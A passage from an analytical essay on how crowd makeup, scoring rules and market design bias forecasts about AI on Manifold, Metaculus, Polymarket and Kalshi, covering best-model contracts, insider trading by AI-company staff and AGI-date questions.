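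The older bias towards Yes makes it harder to tell whether users are biased about AI. Many AI questions have the form "Will AI do this by that date?", so a general tendency to overprice Yes would look like excessive faith in AI progress. The pull towards 50% has a similar effect, because it raises the prices of unlikely breakthroughs. Detecting a bias specific to AI would require comparing AI questions with questions on other subjects that had similar prices, deadlines and trading volume. The calibration figures above don't allow this comparison because they pool all subjects.

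A little evidence suggests that the Democratic lean of Manifold's users didn't bias its prices on political questions. Manifold reports that it did better than every other prediction market in the 2022 midterm elections, and about as well as FiveThirtyEight's model. However, Democrats did better than many people predicted that year, so prices biased toward them would have looked accurate.

The same ambiguity would affect a good record on AI. On the benchmark question where Manifold posted its closing notice, one trader estimated how many of the test's questions were faulty, because that limits the score any model can reach. A crowd that knows such details may predict next year's benchmark results very well. Its record on benchmarks would be much weaker evidence about Manifold's market on the arrival of AGI, where traders' money is tied up for years, or about its markets on human extinction,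 where, as one Manifold user concedes, nobody would be alive to collect winnings if extinction happened.

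## Metaculus's forecasters and their record on AI questions

Metaculus draws forecasters from some of the same circles as Manifold. The physicists Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin founded the site in 2015. Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which promotes the safety of AI and other disruptive technologies. Metaculus describes its community as often inspired by altruistic causes, and the site's main subjects include effective altruism and AI. This suggests that its forecasters take AI seriously, but not necessarily that they expect too much of it.

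### Who forecasts, and what they gain

There is little data on who Metaculus's forecasters are. *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts* (2025), a study of epidemic forecasts, reports that Metaculus has about 15,000 forecasters and collects no demographic data on them. Metaculus surveyed its users in 2023, but the findings it listed first are about the features they wanted, such as multiple-choice questions. Researchers therefore can't calculate a selection gap for Metaculus as Crane and Strumpf did for Kalshi. There also seems to be no survey of Metaculus users' opinions on AI alignment like the one of Manifold users.

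Contests give some idea of where new users come from. Metaculus (2025) reported that more than 3,000 people had joined that year's contest with Astral Codex Ten, twice the previous year's number. A contest with the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates offered $25,000 in prizes and drew over 17,000 registrations from more than 100 countries. Its first edition had led to job offers. Thousands of Brazilians also came to Metaculus around the time of a Portuguese-language tournament.

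Many of these newcomers may never forecast on AI. When Metaculus reviewed its AI questions in 2023, it counted 2,052 users who had forecast on the 64 resolved yes-or-no questions, with an average of about five forecasts each. So the Bridgewater contest could have greatly changed what the average member is like without changing who sets the AI forecasts.

Most users forecast for scores and medals. The main measure of skill is the Peer score, which compares a user with everyone else on the same question. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines it as 100 times the average difference between the user's log score (the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome) and the others' log scores. If one person says 80%, three others say 50% and the event happens, the first person scores 100 × (ln 0.8 − ln 0.5), or 47 points, and the others lose about 16 points each. Users get the best expected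 score by entering the probability they believe, so they gain nothing by exaggerating.

Metaculus also pays a small group of Pro Forecasters for some projects. It recruits them mainly from the users with the best records and looks for people who explain their reasoning clearly. Other forecasters are generally unpaid unless they win a prize. A commenter on *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* suggested that the best forecasters may therefore be at hedge funds or on real-money markets instead.

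### One user, one forecast

Metaculus's median counts one forecast per user, so a user who is certain has no more influence than one who is guessing. *Metaculus and medians* quotes a critic who was confident that the cryptocurrency Tether would not collapse in 2021 but had no way to bet heavily against a collapse ("sell huge size") at 10%. The critic complained that a random person's guess counted as much as an expert's knowledge. The post replies that the median also limits the influence of cranks.

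Users with better information can still influence others through the comments, and Metaculus has a "Changed my mind" button for readers persuaded by a comment. But these users have to convince others, whereas a trader on a prediction market can move the price by buying.

Metaculus computes the median for a yes-or-no question by numbering users' latest forecasts from oldest to newest and weighting forecast number n in proportion to e^√n. In a crowd of 100, the newest 20 forecasts carry about 69% of the weight, so users who update often have more influence. An automatic withdrawal rule, which Metaculus revised in June 2025, eventually removes old forecasts.

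Suppose ten people forecast whether a company will release a certain AI system this year. Four doubters say 5%, 10%, 10% and 15%, and six believers say 50%, 55%, 60%, 60%, 65% and 70%. The table shows the results of combining these forecasts in different ways. For the recency weights, one group updates after the other, and within each group the people with higher forecasts update later.

| Method | Published forecast |
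|---|---|
| Plain median | 52.5% |
| Plain average | 40% |
| Recency-weighted median, doubters updated last | 15% |
| Recency-weighted median, believers updated last | 60% |
| Median with double weight for doubters | 15% |

The plain median follows the majority. If the two most confident believers had never joined and two more doubters had entered 15% and 20%, the median would have been 17.5%. The last row shows the possible effect of weighting by skill if the doubters had better records. Recency weighting can also produce a forecast that goes against the majority, but only because of when people visited the site.

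Until November 2024, Metaculus published the Metaculus Prediction, an aggregate that weighted users by past accuracy. On all questions resolved in 2021, it scored only slightly better than the community prediction, with a Brier score of 0.107 against 0.108. On the 64 AI questions in the 2023 review, the difference was larger, 0.182 against 0.207. Weighting may have removed some of the crowd's bias on AI questions, but the formula also pushed forecasts towards 0% or 100%, which could also explain the improvement. On numeric AI questions, the Metaculus Prediction did slightly worse than the community prediction.

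For numeric questions, unlike yes-or-no ones, Metaculus now averages users' whole probability distributions, according to its account of a 2026 tournament. A minority with extreme expectations therefore shifts the published distribution in proportion to its weight, whereas it might not have affected a median.

### The record on AI questions

The first systematic check dates from 2021, before ChatGPT. It covered 259 AI questions, most of them still open, and used the community prediction a quarter of the way through each question's life. The reviewer sorted results by whether they pointed to faster or less safe AI development than forecast, or slower or safer. The 16 resolved numeric questions split evenly, 8 each way, so the crowd didn't lean in either direction on these questions. It was overconfident, though, since only 2 of the 16 results fell in the range to which forecasters had given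 a 50% chance, when about 8 should have.

The forecasts on yes-or-no questions did overestimate AI progress. They implied that 17 or 18 of 41 AI developments would happen on time, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, chance alone would produce a result that low only 2.5% of the time. But a slow year for AI affects many of them at once, so the reviewer called the evidence weak. Half of the questions also had horizons of 77 days or less, which makes them a poor test of long-range expectations.

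In 2023, Metaculus analyzed its own AI forecasts in response to a claim that they were close to chance. The claim relied on a Brier score of 0.237 for a subset of the questions. On all 64 yes-or-no questions, the community prediction scored 0.207, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. In Metaculus's simulation, even a perfectly calibrated crowd scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time on such questions. On 88 numeric questions, the community scored 0.096 on a comparable scale, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spread the probability evenly over the possible range.

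These scores show that the forecasts were informative. They don't show whether the forecasts were biased towards fast or slow progress, because a Brier score penalises errors in both directions equally. The analysis also combined questions about technical progress with questions about laws, funding and the popularity of research fields, and Metaculus cautioned that a good record across all of these doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular AI question.

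*Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* reports that the community's forecasts scored worse on AI questions than on all questions, with Brier scores of 0.210 and 0.127. The gap could arise because the AI questions were more uncertain, even if the crowd knows as much about AI as about other topics. A perfectly calibrated forecaster scores 0.21 on events with a 30% chance and about 0.127 on events with a 15% chance.

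More recent scores don't separate AI from other subjects. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a community Brier score of 0.084 on 568 questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025. The paper doesn't specify how long before resolution each forecast was taken, and forecasts made just before resolution are much easier. In early 2026 Metaculus compared its Pros with bots on 99 questions, some of them about AI, but didn't include the ordinary crowd.

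Spiro's breakdown by subject comes closest to an updated test for a lean, though its technology category covers much more than AI. The community's probabilities averaged 25 points too high on 16 technology questions that resolved before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and 8 points too low on 8 that resolved afterwards. Spiro suggests that technically literate forecasters may have learned to correct for excessive optimism. Chance could also account for much of the change. If forecasts typically miss by 40 points, an average over 8 questions has a standard error of about 14 points, so the later figure is compatible with no lean.

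### Are the forecasts too shallow?

In a discussion of AI risk estimates published by the forecasting group Samotsvety, one forecaster argued that Metaculus deserves little weight on AI because its incentives favour very shallow forecasts on many questions. He guessed that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had done as much work as reading the Carlsmith report, a long analysis of whether advanced AI might seize power. He also objected that the site combines the views of anyone who opens an account rather than those of a select group of high performers.

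The prize rules support part of this complaint. A user's share of a tournament's prize money is proportional to the square of their total Peer score. Suppose one person spends an hour on each of 40 questions and averages 8 points, for a total of 320. Another spends eight hours on each of 5 questions and averages 20 points, for a total of 100. The first person wins about ten times as much for the same 40 hours. Metaculus says it squares the total to encourage people to forecast early and on every question. Ranking by totals also makes statistical sense, since a high average on five questions may just be luck.

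Few people respond fully to this incentive. In the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a general tournament, only 54 of 1,130 people forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). The typical participant either lost interest or was selective, perhaps choosing questions they knew something about. These figures don't show how carefully anyone worked.

A reply defending Metaculus noted that the research group Epoch had given it a weight of 0.23 when combining expert judgements about AI timelines. Samotsvety received more weight, and three other sources received less. Epoch's choice shows that informed people took Metaculus's forecasts seriously, but this is weaker evidence of their accuracy than a good score would be. The critic asked readers not to overestimate the precision of Samotsvety's numbers either.

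The critic pointed out that weighting users by skill barely improved the forecasts, which seems to weaken his own case for a select group. But the improvement depended on how far away resolution was. Across questions on all subjects, weighting by skill lowered the community's score from 0.092 to 0.087 at resolution, and from 0.145 to 0.111, or 23%, a year earlier. Skill seems to have mattered more on distant questions, whose answers aren't yet clear from the news, and the most important AI questions are distant ones. Later results for the weighted forecast were less favourable.

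### Who writes the questions

Any user can propose a question, and moderators choose which to publish. The subjects they favour include AI and effective altruism. Users' interests therefore influence which questions are asked as well as how they are answered. Readers of Astral Codex Ten suggested every question in *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026), which had $10,000 in prizes, including the questions on AI.

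A biased choice of questions affects the track record, though it need not bias any single probability, because a forecaster can answer 2% to a far-fetched question. People who expect rapid progress tend to ask whether a breakthrough will happen by a certain date, and most breakthroughs don't happen by then. A general tendency to overestimate Yes can therefore look like optimism about AI, as it can on Manifold.

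The criteria can also produce a No that has little to do with AI's abilities. In one case in the 2021 review, an AI system met a question's technical requirements, but nobody had submitted the result to a journal, which the question also required. In other cases, progress on a benchmark fell short, apparently because nobody had tried. Metaculus warns its question writers about such imbalances. A heavy burden of proof favours No, and a question with no clear way to resolve No can only end in Yes or a cancellation.

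Metaculus's record on date questions favors events that happened early, because a question stays open until its event happens. Six of the seven date questions that had resolved by 2021 did so earlier than the crowd expected, but this selection effect makes that weak evidence that forecasters were too cautious. Of five events that the crowd had thought at least 75% likely to have happened by then, only two had. The published scores also omit questions that are overdue for resolution. The person who wrote many of the overdue AI questions promised to resolve up to 40 of them within weeks but still hadn't 18 months later. Nobody knows in which direction such questions would have changed the record.

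### AI systems in the crowd

Bots now forecast alongside people on Metaculus, which runs a bot tournament three times a year with a $50,000 prize pool, mostly using questions from its regular feed. In the spring 2026 edition, 173 bots took part. A team of the best bots scored 1.25 points per question below a team of ten Pros, with a 95% interval from 4.87 below to 2.37 above. Less than a year earlier, the gap had been 20 points. Nine of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot.

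Metaculus excludes bots from the community prediction by default, so they can't bias it directly. Builders of successful bots are a narrow group. *Programming Prescience* (2026) interviewed 15 prize winners, all men and most of them professional software developers. Their opinions about AI may have little effect even on their own bots' forecasts, though, because most bots rely on language models from the same few companies.

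Someone who asks a language model for a probability and enters the answer still counts as a human forecaster. Spiro tested whether such users could make the crowd's errors more alike. He gave the 568 resolved questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, and found that the errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula used earlier for Google's traders, three models with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

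Part of this correlation comes from the events themselves. If two forecasters independently and sensibly put an event at 10% and it happens, both miss by 90 points. The figure therefore overstates how much the models share avoidable mistakes. Still, checking one model's answer against another's gives little protection from a surprise.

Spiro then tested whether the models had influenced people. He took 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched and compared the community prediction before November 2022 with the first one after 1 February 2023. The forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards the truth. Once Spiro accounted for that, a 10-point gap between the crowd and the models was associated with a shift of only 0.2 points towards the models, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36).

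This is weak evidence that AI doesn't affect the crowd. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also covered only about the first two months after ChatGPT's release, before any of the three tested models existed. Forecasters in 2026 have much better tools and more reason to use them. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that Pros use language models too, and cites an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant improved accuracy by 24–28%.

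A crowd's forecast can get worse even when each person's forecast improves. In the earlier example, 100 people whose errors had a correlation of 0.1 produced an average with 0.109 times one person's error variance. Suppose they all start consulting the same model, which cuts each person's error variance by a quarter but raises the correlation to 0.5. The variance of the average is now 0.75 × 0.505, or 0.379 times one person's original error variance, more than three times as large as before. In this example, consulting the model makes the crowd less accurate if it raises the correlation above about 0.14. A median behaves somewhat differently, but it can't cancel an error that most users share either.

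On technology questions, the models Spiro tested were also a poor check on human optimism, because they overestimated the chance of Yes by 25 points on average, almost exactly as much as the Metaculus crowd had before ChatGPT. He suggests that they learned this bias from human writing.

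## Real-money markets on which company has the best AI model

Every month, Polymarket and Kalshi list new contracts on which company or model will lead a public ranking of AI models at the end of the month. Traders in these contracts have money at stake and learn the outcome within weeks, while Metaculus users may wait years for an AI question to resolve. Trading in these contracts on Polymarket peaked at $36 million in December 2025.

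### The ranking and the rules

Both exchanges rely on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare AI models. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. By April 2026 Arena had collected more than 5.3 million of these votes, according to DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April* (2026). It converts them into scores like those of chess players. On the chess scale, a model that leads another by d points should win this share of their comparisons:

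1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In mid-November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,526 points, while Gemini 4 Argon had 1,522 and the best Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, had 1,507, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. By the formula, voters would prefer Carbon to Argon 50.6% of the time and to Claude 52.7% of the time. Traders are therefore betting on slight preferences among Arena's voters, who are themselves self-selected. Presentation can also matter, because both exchanges use scores without Arena's correction for long or heavily formatted answers.

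Polymarket's contracts name a company, while Kalshi's main ones name a model. If Google's Carbon overtakes Google's Argon, a Google contract on Polymarket is unaffected, but an Argon contract on Kalshi becomes worthless. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) shows that none of the models Kalshi had listed finished first in July, September or October 2026, so someone who had bought contracts on all of them would have lost the whole stake. The prices of a company's models on Kalshi therefore can't be added up to give that company's chance of finishing first.

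Polymarket checks the ranking at noon Eastern time on the last day of the month, two hours after Kalshi. For April 2026, the company with the highest-scoring model won, and alphabetical order decided ties, according to the rules in Prediction Hunt's *Which company has the best AI model end of April?* (2026). A tie for first between Anthropic and Google would therefore have paid Anthropic's backers. Polymarket's May contract used Arena's rank first, then the unrounded score, then alphabetical order. Kalshi also starts with rank and breaks ties by score, number of votes and release date.

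DeFi Rate warned in April that the exchanges could pick different winners because one used rank and the other used score. This shouldn't happen if Arena still calculates rank the traditional way, as one plus the number of models that score higher by more than the margin of error. No model scores higher than the top scorer, so the top scorer always ranks first and wins any tie in rank that is broken by score. The two-hour gap between the exchanges' checks is more likely to cause different results.

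### The March 2026 contract

Polymarket opens some contracts months in advance. In December 2025, its traders gave Google a 74% chance of leading at the end of March, according to The Deep View's *Prediction markets*. Google had won every month since at least August. On 5 February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which took first place the next day.

At the start of March, Anthropic's contract cost 54 cents, Google's 24 and OpenAI's 12, while the contract for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, cost 5.5. Google's new Gemini 3.1 Pro was only four points behind Claude on Arena, and OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March. Neither model overtook Claude, and Anthropic's contracts paid a dollar each at the end of the month. That was an 85% return for anyone who had bought at 54 cents. Anyone who had bought Google's contract at 74 cents in December lost the full amount. Polymarket's total volume for the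 contract was $16.2 million. Kalshi's was $0.56 million, even though DeFi Rate counts each Kalshi contract at its one-dollar payout rather than the price paid.

### Who trades the contracts

By about 20 May 2026, 10,893 accounts had traded about $6 million on Polymarket's May contract, or $550 per account, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has the best AI model end of May?*. The June contract already had 7,380 accounts and $5 million in volume. Longer-dated contracts attracted far less trading. In mid-June, Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* showed 89 accounts and $10,000 in volume.

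Nobody seems to have published how concentrated this trading is. If the May contract was as concentrated as Polymarket as a whole, its largest 1% of accounts, about 110, made 79% of the volume, or $4.7 million. The number of people behind the accounts is also uncertain, partly because several people may share a wallet (*The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, 2026). Some volume may also come from people trading with themselves. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) could set only a lower bound on this, because it detected only trades with the same wallet on both sides.

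We know little about what else these traders bet on. If sports traders keep mostly to sport, as Hosseinzadeh and colleagues found, AI traders probably overlap more with crypto and politics traders. In Pew Research Center's sample, the typical crypto trader made 59 trades over six weeks, compared with 13 for the typical politics trader. Much of the money from the profitable wallets in *Beyond Profit Rankings* went into sport and crypto. The study cautions that past profits don't establish expertise in any particular subject, so a trader with an excellent record may have no special knowledge of AI.

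Some of the programs that trade on Kalshi and Polymarket are now language models. *Prediction Arena* (2026) gave AI models real money to trade on both exchanges early in 2026. A language model could bet on whether its own maker will lead the ranking. Nobody has measured how much of the trading in best-model contracts is automated.

The monthly contracts are a tiny part of trading on either exchange. In April 2026 they drew $21.1 million on Polymarket and $1.4 million on Kalshi, or about 0.09% of the nearly $24 billion that Pew Research Center reports was traded on the two exchanges that month. In July their share was about 0.02%, because total trading had reached $53 billion and the monthly contracts drew less than $10 million. These figures leave out other AI contracts, such as those on release dates. But even if trading in all AI contracts was ten times as large, it would have been less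 than 1% of the April total.

### Why views on AI risk matter little here

People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe and people who think it is overhyped can look at the same ranking, and neither view implies that Google will be ahead of Anthropic on 31 October. Type dependence is therefore low, so even a very unrepresentative crowd should produce little bias. Traders who bet based on their general opinion of AI also lose money within weeks and have less to bet the next month.

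A belief in rapid progress could still have a small effect on prices, since faster progress may mean that the lead changes more often. Traders with this belief would underprice the current leader and overprice its rivals. The effect should fade as the month goes on, because rivals have less time left to release a better model.

A separate Kalshi contract tested traders' faith in progress more directly, because it depended on how high the top score would go, whichever company achieved it. In April 2026 the best model had 1,506 points, and traders saw a 46% chance that some model would reach 1,550 before July and a 30% chance of 1,575, according to DeFi Rate. The top score was still 1,539 in late November, so probably neither happened. The traders may have expected too much of AI, but one failed forecast of 46% is weak evidence of that. The contract's trading volume was also only $77,000, so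 its price may reflect very few people's views.

### How accurate the prices have been

There seems to be no published accuracy score for the best-model contracts. The table lists six Polymarket prices from news and odds sites, including an October price from a Taiwanese report, *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026). The Brier scores are for the favourite's contract only.

| Date of price | Contract month | Favourite | Winner | Brier score |
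|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-August 2025 | August 2025 | OpenAI, 73% | Google | 0.53 |
| December 2025 | March 2026 | Google, 74% | Anthropic | 0.55 |
| December 2025 | June 2026 | Google, 65% | Anthropic | 0.42 |
| Start of March 2026 | March 2026 | Anthropic, 54% | Anthropic | 0.21 |
| Mid-April 2026 | April 2026 | Anthropic, 93.5% | Anthropic | 0.004 |
| 13 October 2026 | October 2026 | Google, 70% | Google | 0.09 |

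The average is 0.30, worse than the 0.25 that a constant 50% would score. The prices implied that about 4.3 of the six favourites would win, and three did. Six prices are far too few to show that the market is inaccurate, particularly because the two December misses share a cause, Anthropic's rise in 2026. The sample also isn't random. The August price was newsworthy because it was so wrong, and a contract that sat at 98% all month would attract less comment.

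A proper test would record every company's price on fixed dates, such as 30, 14 and 3 days before each check, and compare those prices with the simple rule of always picking the previous month's winner. That rule would have been right in 12 of 14 cases from August 2025 to October 2026, so a market that merely favoured the current leader would look accurate over this period.

### Loyalty to a company or its owner

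Fans of a company could keep its contracts overpriced, and anyone who bought them every month would then lose money over time. The misses in the table involve more than one company. Traders overestimated OpenAI in August 2025, just after it released GPT-5, and Google in December, after a strong year. This looks more like an overreaction to recent success than loyalty.

Even that judgment may be too harsh, because the company that led at the end of one month still led three months later in 8 of 12 cases, or 67%. That is not far below the 74% chance that traders in December gave Google of leading at the end of March.

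Traders seem most likely to be loyal to an owner in xAI's case, because Musk has so many devoted followers. They priced xAI at 5.5% for March 2026. In late July they gave it a 3% chance of leading in December, according to Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December*. The company won none of the 15 months from August 2025 to October 2026. But if its true chance had been 5.5% every month, it would have had a 43% chance of losing all 15. The probability of an unbroken run of losses would fall below 5% only after 53 months.

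A quicker test is to compare xAI with other unlikely winners. Casual bettors tend to overpay for longshots, so only an extra premium on xAI would suggest loyalty to Musk. Robinhood offered its customers a weekly version of the contract, *Best AI this week* (2026). For 20 June, xAI's Grok cost 2 cents, the same as ChatGPT and less than Gemini at 3 cents. The five listed contracts together cost $1.05 and could pay at most $1, so prices were slightly too high overall, but Grok's did not stand out.

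Kalshi's traders may have favoured Anthropic in a contract on a different ranking, LiveBench's average score for coding. In August 2026 they bid nearly 60 cents on Anthropic to lead on 31 December. A panel of eight gave it a median chance of only 35%, slightly below OpenAI's, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). Anthropic had the top model at the time, but OpenAI had four of the top six. The gap of about 25 points is large, though the panel could be wrong rather than the traders. The panel also gave a 9.5% chance of winning to companies without a Kalshi contract, and if one of them won, every contract would pay nothing. Traders who overlooked this would have overpriced all the listed companies, even if they had no loyalty to Anthropic.

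### Trading by AI-company staff

Employees who bet on their own company may do so out of loyalty, like the optimistic traders in Google's internal market, or because they have inside information. Inside information is most useful for contracts on release dates, because staff at a single company can know the answer. It is less useful for contracts on which company has the best model, because a Google employee may know that a strong Google model is coming but not what Anthropic is about to release.

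A Polymarket contract on whether Google would release Gemini 3.0 Flash by 15 December 2025 drew about $2 million from 1,171 accounts, according to Polymarket Explorer. That is about $1,700 per account, three times the figure for the May best-model contract. An average that high could reflect heavy betting by insiders or by confident outsiders.

In the clearest case, OpenAI confirmed in February 2026 that it had fired an employee over such trades. The company told Wired that the employee had used confidential information "in connection with external prediction markets (e.g. Polymarket)", as quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading*.

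Other evidence of insider trading is circumstantial. Gizmodo reported that Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspicious, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new wallets bet $309,486 on the right outcome. Unusual Whales looked for new accounts and unusually large bets, among other signs. Those criteria would also catch an outsider acting on a good rumour, and the 13 wallets could belong to one person. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, and four accounts made over $13,000 by betting that it would release a new language model by the 13th, Drew reported in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*.

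The largest case involves an employee of an AI company, but his bets were not on AI. In May 2026, federal prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. They allege that he used confidential search data to risk about $2.75 million on Polymarket and made about $1.2 million (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). The bets were on which people would rank highest in Google's list of the year's searches. Google put him on leave, and in September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026).

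### The rules and their effect on prices

OpenAI's policies forbid staff from using confidential information for personal gain, including in prediction markets. Federal law may also apply. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Sues Engineer for Misappropriation of Data to Trade Event Contracts* reports that the CFTC, in a parallel civil case against Spagnuolo, treats Polymarket's contracts as swaps, a type of derivative covered by the Commodity Exchange Act. The alleged offence is misusing an employer's information, so the law could apply to staff at private AI companies as well as listed ones. The law firm Akin Gump's *DOJ and CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases in Prediction Markets* (2026) advises both kinds of company to review their controls. Spagnuolo's case also suggests that living abroad and using an offshore exchange offer little protection from American prosecutors.

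The exchanges have become stricter. Polymarket's chief executive once spoke favourably about informed trading, but by August 2026 the company had referred dozens of its own traders to the Justice Department (Tupikova, 2026). Kalshi suspended one of the YouTuber MrBeast's video editors for two years and fined him $20,000 after he traded about $4,000 on MrBeast's videos with near-perfect success (Fortune, 2026). Such cases are easier to trace on Kalshi, which checks traders' identities, than on Polymarket, where investigators must first link a wallet to a person.

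Insiders' trades can improve a price, but nobody has measured whether they did so in AI contracts. The timing of the browser bets suggests that any benefit was brief. Suppose a 30-day contract trades at 20%, insiders push it to 80% for the last 40 hours, and the event happens. The Brier score falls from 0.64 to 0.04 for those 40 hours, but its average over the month falls only to 0.61. Someone who checks the price a week before the event learns nothing from the insiders, and the people who sell to the insiders lose money.

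Earlier trading would make the price more informative, but it would also reveal more of the company's plans. The best-model contracts show little sign of such trading. In December 2025, less than two months before Anthropic released the model that took the lead, Google was still the clear favourite for March. People who knew about the model either mostly did not trade, bet too little to move the price, or did not expect it to win.

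## The date of artificial general intelligence on several venues

The monthly best-model contracts rely on a public ranking, but AGI has no agreed measure. Someone betting on its date has to predict both how fast the technology will advance and what other people will accept as AGI. As of late 2026, none of the AGI questions on the four venues appears to have resolved Yes. A few have resolved No, including the questions on AGI before 2024 and before 2025 in the same series as Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, and a Metaculus question on whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of releasing it.

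### What each question counts as AGI

Metaculus has two main questions, and each requires a single AI system to pass several tests. The weaker version requires a Turing test, in which judges chat with a machine and a person and try to tell them apart, plus a school maths exam, a language test and a video game. The harder version, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), requires a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine. The system must also assemble a model car, average 90% on a test of academic knowledge, and solve 90% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt. According to *Forecasting AGI*, a comparison of venues from early 2025, robotics would probably be the last requirement to be met. An AI that could do every kind of office work but couldn't build the car would leave the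 question open.

On Manifold's *AGI When?*, traders bet on the year in which an AI can pass a demanding Turing test. They doubt that anyone has planned such a test, and one argued that no company will ever train an AI to lie as well as the test requires. They also discussed an experiment in which people picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time in five-minute conversations, but they expect the market to require conversations lasting hours.

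Manifold has a separate series of questions on whether AGI will arrive before 2028, before 2029 and so on, where AGI means a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. In November 2025 a moderator tied the series to another Manifold question, *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*, which focuses on "drop-in remote workers" (AI systems that could take over a remote employee's job).

Some Manifold questions resolve according to a poll of users. *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI?* stays open until more than half of respondents say that the previous year had AGI. For another, users vote every month on whether weak AGI exists, and a third already thought it did when the market opened. In these markets, the makeup of the crowd can change the outcome as well as the forecast. If many people who regard today's chatbots as AGI joined the site and voted, a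 market could resolve Yes without any change in the technology.

The real-money exchanges settle their AGI contracts on company announcements. Kalshi's broadest contract pays if any company officially announces that it has achieved AGI, according to *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a listing by the crypto wallet Solflare. Phrases such as "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" don't count. But the announcement only needs coverage from two news organisations on a long list, so a start-up looking for publicity could trigger the payout. Other contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket require the announcement to come from OpenAI.

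*Forecasting AGI* warned that OpenAI might announce AGI as marketing, but also gave a reason for OpenAI to be careful. Under a deal in force at the time, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, which the two companies had reportedly defined as a system able to generate $100 billion in profits. The price of a contract on whether a company will announce AGI therefore partly reflects traders' forecasts of that company's legal and commercial decisions.

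### The chance by the end of 2030

The table converts the forecasts to a common date where possible. They come from different months of 2026, so gaps of a few points mean little.

| Venue and event | Forecast made | Closes | Participants | Chance by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weaker tests | July–October | 2200 | 1,800 | About 80% |
| Metaculus, harder tests | July–October | 2199 | 1,900 | 51% |
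| Kalshi, any company announces | June | End of 2030 | Unknown | 73% |
| Kalshi, OpenAI announces | April | End of 2029 | Unknown | About 51% |
| Manifold, any intellectual task | April–May | End of 2027 and 2028 | 305 and 249 | About 50% |
| Manifold, demanding Turing test | May | 2050 | 1,100 | 18% at most |
| Polymarket, OpenAI announces | June | End of 2026 | 504 | None (12–13% by end of 2026) |

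Only Kalshi's 73% is quoted directly. Metaculus's median for the harder tests was 8 November 2030, so the chance by the end of that year was just over half. Its forecast for the weaker tests reached 75% by November 2029, and the figure in the table comes from extending that curve by 14 months. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* gives Kalshi prices of 26% for an announcement before 2028 and 44% before 2030. The figure of 51% assumes that the yearly rate implied by those prices continues for another year. The Manifold estimate uses the same method, starting from 15% in *Will we get AGI before 2028?* and 29% in *Will we get AGI before 2029?*.

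For the Turing-test question, the site displays an "expected" year, which was 2046 in May. This is a mean that counts any year after 2049 as 2049. The mean was 3 years below that maximum. Answers of 2030 or earlier are at least 19 years below it, so they can have had at most 3/19 of the probability, or 16%. Allowing for rounding in the displayed year raises that limit to 18%.

People easily mistake this mean for a median. When the site displayed 2031, one trader added up the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 and got 62%, so the median was 2029 or earlier. In late 2025 The Information reported that Manifold's traders considered AGI equally likely before and after 2036. That may be the same mistake, since a few months later Manifold displayed 2036 as the expected year for the Turing-test question.

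The estimates range from under 18% to about 80%, and estimates on a single venue can differ by about half that range. The estimates for Metaculus's two questions differ by 29 points, and those for Manifold's two differ by at least 32. Kalshi's traders give a 71% chance that any company will announce AGI before 2030 and a 44% chance that OpenAI will. Different people may answer each question, but differences in wording probably explain much of the spread.

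Metaculus also has a question on how long superintelligence will take after weak AGI, and the median forecast is 28 months. Adding that to the weak-AGI median of September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the harder tests. Medians don't add exactly, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question. Still, it would be odd to expect a superintelligent AI before one that can assemble a model car, so forecasters may be answering these questions separately.

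The fairest comparison between crowds is on whether OpenAI will announce by the end of 2026 that it has achieved AGI, because three venues have markets on nearly the same event. The probability was 12% in March on Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* and 15% in April on Kalshi. In June, the Polymarket price was 12 to 13 cents, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*. Manifold's play-money price was within about 3 points of the real-money prices, but it came from only ten traders, who could have copied it from the exchanges.

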